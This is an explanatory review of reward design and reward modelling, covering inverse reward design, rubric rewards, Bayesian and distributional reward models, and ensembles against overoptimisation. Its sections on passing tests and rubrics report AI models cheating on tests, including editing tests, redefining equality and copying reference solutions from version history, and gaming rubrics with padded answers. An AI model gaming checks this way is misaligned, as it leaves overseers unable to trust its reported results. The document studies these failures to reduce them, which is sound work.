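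If Alice chooses from a short list of rewards, the sum is short as well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces writing a single reward with a series of such choices. In its example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She wants a low price, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the program picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and doesn't notice because the program never wrongly picked one. The program then offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the second reveals the missing penalty.

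The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This gain is the program's uncertainty about which option Alice will choose, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction rules out questions that Alice herself would answer at random.

In simulations, after as few as five answers, even randomly chosen short lists led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did, and actively chosen lists did better still. To run the original method exactly for comparison, Mindermann and colleagues had to cut the number of candidate true rewards from a million to 10,000. But the simulated designers chose their answers using the same formula that the program used to interpret them, so the test was much easier than one with real people would be.

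Other successors change what the designer does. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them as independent pieces of evidence, so the designer doesn't need a single reward that works in all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) picks the next environment to show the designer. In simulated driving, the environments it picked were more useful than random ones or ones that looked difficult. It picked, for example, a road with only two other cars, where the written reward led to a crash.

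### How engineers write rewards in practice

Many published rewards fail simple checks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. In 13, the reward clearly depended on rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as on outcomes. For nine papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the scores of a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination, and the crash scored higher in seven of the nine.

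Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward would be higher for leaving it parked. If a completed trip scores 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, driving scores higher on average as long as more than one trip in three succeeds. Under all nine rewards, driving could still score higher than parking when the car crashed more often than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, the car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver, though one of the nine was for a racing game. A possible reason for a light crash penalty is that a heavy one teaches an unskilled car never to move. They answer that a team can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

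Researchers behind eight of the papers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had also used trial and error. They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small gridworld in which an agent had to stay fed for as many steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners.

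Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the reward did worse than the best policy for the task. The share of rewards that worked was 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants (83%) made the mistake of scoring how good each state seemed, without considering the total reward a policy could collect over time. One gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because that was better than being both, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever. Participants also fitted their rewards to whichever learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

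Booth and colleagues see the layout result as support for inverse reward design, and it fits the idea that a reward is good evidence only about situations like those the designer had in mind. The other mistakes fit less well, because the formula treats a designer's errors as random, with worse rewards less likely, and most of these designers made the same error. A system that took their rewards as noisy but unbiased evidence could become confident in the wrong weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work.

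Language models can now do the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems in which a model writes rewards as code, trains a policy on each and revises the rewards. High-scoring policies often behaved strangely. Of 67 policies learned for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

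*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the rewards that two such systems wrote for 20 manipulation tasks. Agents scored highly while failing the task under 10.4% of the rewards from one system, Eureka, and 4.7% of those from the other. Eureka writes eight candidate rewards per round, trains a policy on each and keeps the candidate whose policy scores best. A program like Mindermann's would need the eight candidates and the resulting behaviours to question a designer, but Eureka discards seven of them.

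### What a passing test is evidence of

Engineers reward coding models when their programs pass tests, and mathematics models when their final answers match known ones. A pass is evidence that the model did the task, and its strength depends on how often a bad solution would also pass. Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks, and correct solutions pass 95% of the time and bad ones 5%. A pass then means a 97% chance that the model did the task. If the model learns tricks that let half of its bad solutions pass, the chance falls to 74%. Training rewards these tricks as much as correct solutions, so it can make a pass weaker evidence that the model did the task.

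In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, told models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of tasks in large software projects when they changed one expected result, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On small self-contained problems with one changed result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Models cheated in several ways, including editing the tests and redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

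GPT-5 cheated on 92% of small problems with contradictory tests under the loosest prompt, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the large projects, letting it flag a task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging is close to Russell's proposal, because when the tests and the instructions conflict about the objective, the model refers the question to someone who can settle it. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

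Prompting had less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Judges ruled against the submitted solution 57.1% of the time, and a prompt stressing validity lowered that rate by only about 6 percentage points.

The latest models cheat much less on at least one major benchmark. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs. They call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect a real solution, and a "violation" if there is also direct evidence that the model knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, models often found the reference solution in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation.

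| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The comparison is rough because the models did not all have the same access to project history or the internet. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the count. But this explains little of Anthropic's improvement, because on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. On Terminal-Bench, where violations were much rarer, the rate rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

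Passing a test is stronger evidence that a program works when engineers combine it with evidence of a different kind. *EvilGenie* (2025) holds some tests back, since a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one may have been written to fit the visible ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more thorough check during training. An AI judge inspects each program that passes, and programs it classifies as successful cheats get no reward. Other judges check whether tasks that no attempt solved had incomplete instructions, and whether hidden tests require something the instructions didn't mention. These engineers treat tests as fallible, but the judge's verdict is yes or no, so a program that is probably cheating gets the same zero reward as one that is certainly cheating.

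### Rubrics and their weights

For tasks without a test, such as giving medical advice, engineers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall) and gives each one a weight. Those weights are guesses about trade-offs, much like Alice's.

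The criteria can also fail to capture what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on the literal request rewards beginner vocabulary lists, whatever the user's level. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several model responses and restate what the user wants before they write any criteria.

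Even when the criteria are sensible, the method of adding them up can make a model's answers much worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. The reward encouraged such answers. In edits to 300 answers, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused.

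Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. The wording of a rubric therefore doesn't determine how to combine its parts, and a team that picks a weighted sum settles a large uncertainty by default.

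*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger graders reduced exploitation but did not end it. When the rubric omitted important failures, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original.

Few methods maintain several candidate rubrics or sets of weights. The closest is rubric dropout, in which each training step ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit ensemble of objectives. Late in training on science questions, the paper's largest model averaged 57.4 under a stronger grader when half the criteria were dropped in training, and 50.4 without dropout. On medical questions the gain was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1. But the paper also shows that dropout leaves the average training signal unchanged apart from its scale, much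 as averaging several rewards produces a single reward. Dropout adds noise, mostly to responses whose advantage depends on one criterion. This makes it harder for the policy to learn an easy way to game the rubric, but doesn't teach it that the rubric is uncertain.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do compute a probability distribution, using a method from educational testing. They treat each verdict as evidence about a response's hidden quality z. If Pⱼ(z) is the chance that a response of quality z meets criterion j, then

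P(z | verdicts) ∝ P(z) · ∏ Pⱼ(z) · ∏ (1 − Pⱼ(z)),

where the first product covers the criteria met and the second those missed. Training then uses only the most probable z as the reward and drops the rest of the distribution. The same model does help to choose which criteria are worth grading. With half the grading, the trained model came within 0.1 points of one trained the standard way on every criterion. All of this assumes that the criteria measure one shared quality, so the distribution cannot express doubt about whether the rubric measures the right thing.

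*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) looks for rubric weights that still rank attempts correctly when the grader's scores are slightly off, but it also produces a single set of weights. Choosing better weights may not help much. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trained agents to act safely, weights that the grader wrote for each case did about as well as one fixed set, which was up to 3 points safer.

A closer equivalent of inverse reward design would account for which responses the rubric's writer had read. Those responses correspond to Alice's training map. A rubric written after reading a few ordinary answers is weak evidence about a 10,900-character one. The exact calculation would require training a language model on every rubric the writer might have produced, which would take more compute than any team has. It would be far easier to show the writer a few answers that alternative rubrics would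 reward and ask which is best.

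## Reward models that report how unsure they are

Unlike a rubric's weights, which somebody chose, a reward model's weights come from fitting a neural network to people's comparisons, so engineers can use standard statistical methods to estimate how far to trust its scores.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ is

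P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The formula follows from assuming that a rater perceives each response's true score with some random noise and picks the response that seems better. It is exact if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

To build the model, engineers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer. The new layer turns the embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, into one score. Training minimises

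L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the person preferred. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart, with a force of 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to the person's choice. The force is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the model gives 95%, but it never reaches zero. If each pair has only one label, a large network can therefore keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps, even on pairs where a second person would have disagreed.

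A single score also doesn't show how much data supports it. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small chatbot trained for too long against a reward model. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the chatbot wrote a long string of phrases like "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this 7.1, while a larger gold model scored it −0.9. Nothing in the 7.1 distinguishes this gibberish from an ordinary answer with the same score that resembles thousands in the training data.

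Several models together can reveal the difference. Suppose two reward models both give a response a 50% chance of winning a comparison. For another response, one model gives 10% and the other 90%. The average is 50% each time, but in the first case the models agree that people would split evenly, and in the second they don't know what people would choose. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome separates the two:

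total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

The total is 0.25 for both responses. All of it is aleatoric for the first response, while the second has 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric.

### Ways to compute a range

The most direct method is a full ensemble. Engineers train K reward models that differ in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and sometimes give each one its own resample of the comparisons. The score is the average r̄, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

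u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

The models should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. But K models need K times as much compute to train and run, and K times as much storage, so most researchers look for less demanding methods. *RewardUQ* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, compares four of these, and the settings below come from that paper.

One method is to freeze a language model and train 20 small networks, called heads, on its embeddings. Each head has two layers of 128 units. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the 20 heads have about 11 million weights in total, while the language model has billions. Because the heads all take the same embedding as input, they could easily converge on the same answer. The loss therefore includes a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights.

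The members of an ensemble of LoRA adapters can differ more, because each of the eight has its own adapters throughout the network and so produces its own embeddings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, the two thin matrices together have under 1% as many weights as W.

Monte Carlo dropout turns one model into an ensemble by switching off a random selection of units each time the model scores a response. The ETH team applied it to a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the chatbot itself to the comparisons. Apart from a term shared by every response to the same prompt, the implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. Scoring a response with 20 different random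 selections gives 20 rewards, and their standard deviation is the measure of uncertainty. The engineer chooses the dropout rate, so the measured uncertainty depends partly on that choice.

A Bayesian linear head needs no ensemble. The score is θᵀz, where z is the embedding and θ the weights of the last layer. Before training, each weight has a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation then treats the posterior as another bell curve, centred on the best-fitting weights and narrow in the directions where moving away from them quickly worsens the fit. That curvature is

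H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where w is p(1 − p) for the model's predicted probability p. The posterior covariance of the weights is H⁻¹, and the predictive variance of a response's score is zᵀH⁻¹z.

Suppose the embedding has two features, and the data consist of 400 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and are equal in the second. With w at 0.25, its value when the model is undecided, and λ at 1, H is 101 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A response with a value of 3 on the first feature and 0 on the second has an uncertainty of about 0.3. If those values are swapped, the uncertainty is 3, because the data contain no information about the second feature's weight and its posterior equals its prior. The same thing happened to the lava weight in inverse reward design.

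| Method | What engineers train | Work needed to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K complete models | K complete models |
| Small heads | 20 heads on a frozen model | One pass through the model, then 20 small heads |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapters | 8 passes through the model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One model, by DPO | One pass through the model and one through its original version, then the last layer 20 times |
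| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer | One pass, then a matrix product |
| Mean-and-variance head | One model with a second output | One pass |

The mean-and-variance head in the last row is the cheapest, but it measures something different, namely how far judgements of the same response vary.

### Centring the scores

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This is harmless in a single reward model, but in an ensemble it can make the spread of scores a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose one head scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. Both heads give A the same 73% chance of being preferred. Yet the standard deviation of each reply's score is 7.1, and the two replies' ranges overlap so much that the ensemble appears to have no clear preference.

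The ETH team therefore adds a second penalty to the loss:

(γ/n) Σ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, so both heads would score A near 0.5 and B near −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. Because it applies to each pair separately, it also removes constants that vary from prompt to prompt, which the loss ignores. The team calls centring crucial and often overlooked, although the best settings it found for some base models had the penalty switched off.

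An engineer who only needs to compare two replies could instead take the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, because any constant added to both scores cancels. But penalising a single reply for its uncertainty requires a common zero.

### Comparing the methods

The four methods in *RewardUQ* each score a reply as a range, r ± βu, where r is the estimated reward, u is its uncertainty and β is a multiplier chosen in advance. *RewardUQ* then bounds the probability that people prefer one reply to another by comparing the top of each reply's range with the bottom of the other's. If A scores 2 ± 0.5 and B scores 1 ± 0.5, the probability that people prefer A is between 50% and 88%.

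The team started from two families of models. Qwen3 is a set of general language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, which its developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods needed so much computing power that the team stopped at 4 billion parameters. The team trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). It tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

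The accuracy measure counts a prediction as confident if the two ranges don't overlap. Let W be the share of comparisons the model gets right, CT the share it gets right confidently, and CF the share it gets wrong confidently. The ranking score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 50 of those correct answers but only 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.48. An equally accurate model that is confident about everything scores 0.40.

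To measure calibration, the team groups predictions of similar probability and compares each group's average with how often people made that choice. A second measure, for the bounds, counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside them. A range from 0% to 100% would score perfectly, so this measure is informative only alongside a score that rewards confidence.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better with Skywork than with plain Qwen3, where LoRA ensembles and dropout beat them. Most earlier studies had started from general models, and the team concludes that many could have done better with a different starting model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes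 to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, though the small heads' bounds became much worse on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

For a team that wants a range now, these results favour adding a linear or small-head method to an existing reward model, which also needs the least compute. But the range covers only uncertainty about the last layer. If the embedding doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a confidently worded one, all 20 heads share the problem, and the matrix H doesn't reflect it. RewardBench is also a fixed set of responses, whereas training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model scores too high. The ETH team chose not to run tests inside reinforcement learning, so its rankings don't show which range would be reliable there.

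### Bayesian reward models

Selection experiments come closer to that situation. Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to all of a reward model's LoRA weights after ordinary training. The variance formula is the same as for the linear head, but with the embedding replaced by the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on pairs of responses labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 1,000 prompts, they then drew 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot and used the proxy to pick the best of n.

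With a single ordinary reward model, overoptimisation began once n was large. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the proxy's score gave considerably better choices. The penalty grew with n, so the responses that the proxy overrated also tended to have wide ranges. An ordinary ensemble also beat the single model, and an ensemble of Laplace models did better still. One consistent gold model supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows that the range can indicate a lack of data, but not how it behaves when people disagree.

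Successors published in 2026 change how the model represents rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward as θᵀΦ, where θ contains the strengths of many hidden factors in one response and Φ contains each factor's weight across all responses. No entry in either can be negative. Gamma priors favour values near zero, so few factors are active in any response and few carry weight overall. A network predicts a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, for each entry of θ. The spread of θ represents noise in people's judgements, and the spread of Φ represents doubt about the weights.

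On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with 40,000 comparisons, the results were:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (held out) | HHH Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| Non-negative Bayesian | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

InfoRM is an earlier method that limits how much information about a response reaches the score. The Bayesian model's scores also correlated less with length. On pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation was 0.123, compared with 0.488 under Bradley–Terry. With 1,000 training examples, the Bayesian model matched the RewardBench accuracy that Bradley–Terry reached with 20,000. The gain was much smaller for a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, from 93.1% to 93.6%.

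Duan and colleagues also used their reward model to train a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original model's 31%, and judged the rest ties. The paper reports that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0%, but its individual scores for the original model average 67.5%. Nearly all of the rise from 67.5% comes from two benchmarks, the trivia test TriviaQA and the reading test RACE.

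These tests measure how good the average score is, whereas the best-of-n experiment used the spread around it. A prior that discourages reliance on many features at once can improve a score even if nobody uses the uncertainty. The length result and InfoRM's similar performance on two of the three tests both fit that explanation well. A team could reasonably adopt the method for its accuracy, but would still have to check the uncertainty ranges separately.

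### When people disagree

All of these methods except the non-negative one assume that a single true reward lies behind the comparisons, and treat disagreement between people as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they followed.

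In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. Including it is then worth 3.2 units per user on average. But users prefer the reply without it four to one, and comparisons record only which reply each person prefers, not by how much, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the reply that includes it 1.4 points below the alternative.

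Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating another candidate. Borda count gives the same order as average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also show that no method can, in general, recover average value from comparisons alone.

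Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A has an average winning chance of 80% and B has 70%. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 60% and B wins, although most raters prefer A.

To detect such conflicts, the paper replaces the single score with a distribution. In the mean-and-variance version, a response's value to a randomly chosen rater follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Training minimises

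−log Φ( (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(s⁺² + s⁻²) ),

where Φ here stands for the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, which allows more than one peak. In both, the spread is aleatoric, since it describes hidden context rather than a lack of data. A narrow spread for the gibberish about quality would therefore be no reassurance, because it says nothing about whether the model has seen similar text.

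The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the criterion. The paper reports r², the share of variation in value that the response itself explains. With the mean-and-variance head, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the head detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for it. The categorical head gave lower values in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so r² is better for comparing datasets under one head than for measuring how much people disagree.

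The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Such answers can look helpful, and an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The categorical head did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by the average of its distribution, but for 13.4% when it ranked them by the value at the bottom 1%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by a low quantile suits jailbreaks because a low score on either objective is enough to rank a reply low. It could make the Pell Grant case worse, because it would count the majority's mild dislike and ignore the minority's large benefit.

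### What comparisons cannot determine

The standard deviations a variance head predicts have no fixed scale, so a value of 2 has no fixed meaning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, if two replies' means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer the first reply, and it predicts the same if the difference and both standard deviations are 10. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions either. The r² measure is unaffected by the scaling because the common factor cancels.

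Their solution is to ask two more questions about single responses: is this one above a low bar, and is it above a high bar? If the bars are τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the shares who say yes, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above the first and 50% put it above the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1.

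A plain mean-and-variance head did about as well as Bradley–Terry in tests on four datasets with several raters per comparison, and adding the two extra labels usually improved it. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with the plain head, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with the extra labels. On another benchmark, PPE-P, two of the three versions with extra labels did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry.

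The extra labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, not from people, so some of the gain may come from the knowledge of stronger models. A single judge's yes or no can set the reward scale, but it doesn't directly measure how much people disagree. Asking several people whether a response is good, acceptable or bad would do both.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape for a response that divides raters. If half of them value a joke at 9 and half at 1, the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 5, a value nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters agreed only about 63% of the time on Anthropic's dataset, and replaces the score with a small diffusion model. This model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible reward is left. Repeating the process gives a sample of rewards that can have as many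 peaks as needed to fit the data. The underlying language model is frozen and runs only once, so each extra sample takes little compute. On responses that several people had rated, the samples had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more.

One version learned from 569,000 examples with explicit ratings on up to 19 attributes. A second version had only comparisons to learn from, so its training used invented rewards that put the preferred response one point above the other response. The shape of the second version's distribution depends partly on that one-point gap.

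Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put the differences in the raters instead of the responses. Everyone shares one reward, but a factor g, which depends on information such as a rater's age or education, multiplies the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ( g · [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] ).

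When one reply's reward is one point higher than another's, a rater with g at 2 picks the better reply 88% of the time, a rater with g at 0 guesses, and a rater with g at −1 picks it only 27% of the time. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward with the factors fixed and improving the factors with the reward fixed, because each step is easier than optimizing both at once. It also produces confidence intervals, so a team can test whether the gap between two replies' scores could be estimation error.

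This model works well for raters who differ in how careful they are, but poorly for raters who want different things. If the factor depended on income in the Pell Grant example, the model could fit low-income students' choices only by making their factor negative. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative factor as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. As more data came in, the confidence intervals would narrow around a reward that was wrong for those students.

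### Supplying the context

If the reward model lacks context, another remedy is to supply some. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put example comparisons before the pair to be judged. The model then predicts a Beta distribution over the probability that a person with the standards reflected in those examples prefers the first reply. The mean μ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a second output, τ, sets how narrow the distribution is, with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1). The loss rewards probability on the preferred reply and penalises KL divergence from a uniform prior. In the main version, the penalty's weight is λ/N, where N is the number of examples.

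The model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of chat, safety, code and mathematics, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the benefit is flexibility more than accuracy. To test flexibility, the experimenters reversed the preferred reply in a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its choices on new moral dilemmas in the same proportion. The average error was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. This error measures how closely the model tracks a mixture of standards, but not whether its stated probabilities match how often people agree.

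The penalty accounted for most of the improvement. In a related test with 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty and 0.10 with it.

The narrowness τ is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a labelled pair is lowest when τ equals 2 + N/λ, which is 82 for eight examples and a λ of 0.1. The same algebra gives 82 for a pair on which raters split evenly, since only μ changes. An ideally trained model would therefore output the same τ for every pair with the same number of examples, however relevant those examples were. Any variation in τ among such pairs must come from imperfect fitting, so τ is a doubtful measure of evidence.

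The confidence output may still be useful in practice. Hong and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with a reward that multiplies the score by this confidence. The model solved 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4% with a reward for matching the known answers. With λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, it solved 50.2%.

The same flexibility means that choosing the examples is part of setting the objective. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest replies, the reward model matched those preferences with up to 89% accuracy.

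## Training against an ensemble of reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how overoptimisation depends on the reward model and its data. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a chatbot against each one. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

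The gold reward peaked and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The number α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since KL divergence is d², the gain peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which it returns to zero. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

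Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable reward only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to their theory, the KL divergence a team allows should grow with the logarithm of that number, so 500 times as much data justifies only about 6 more units of KL divergence.

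Ensembles are another way to delay the point at which further optimization makes responses worse. If one reward model overrates a strange response by accident, others trained slightly differently may not.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn several scores into one reward:

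- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the engineer chooses λ.

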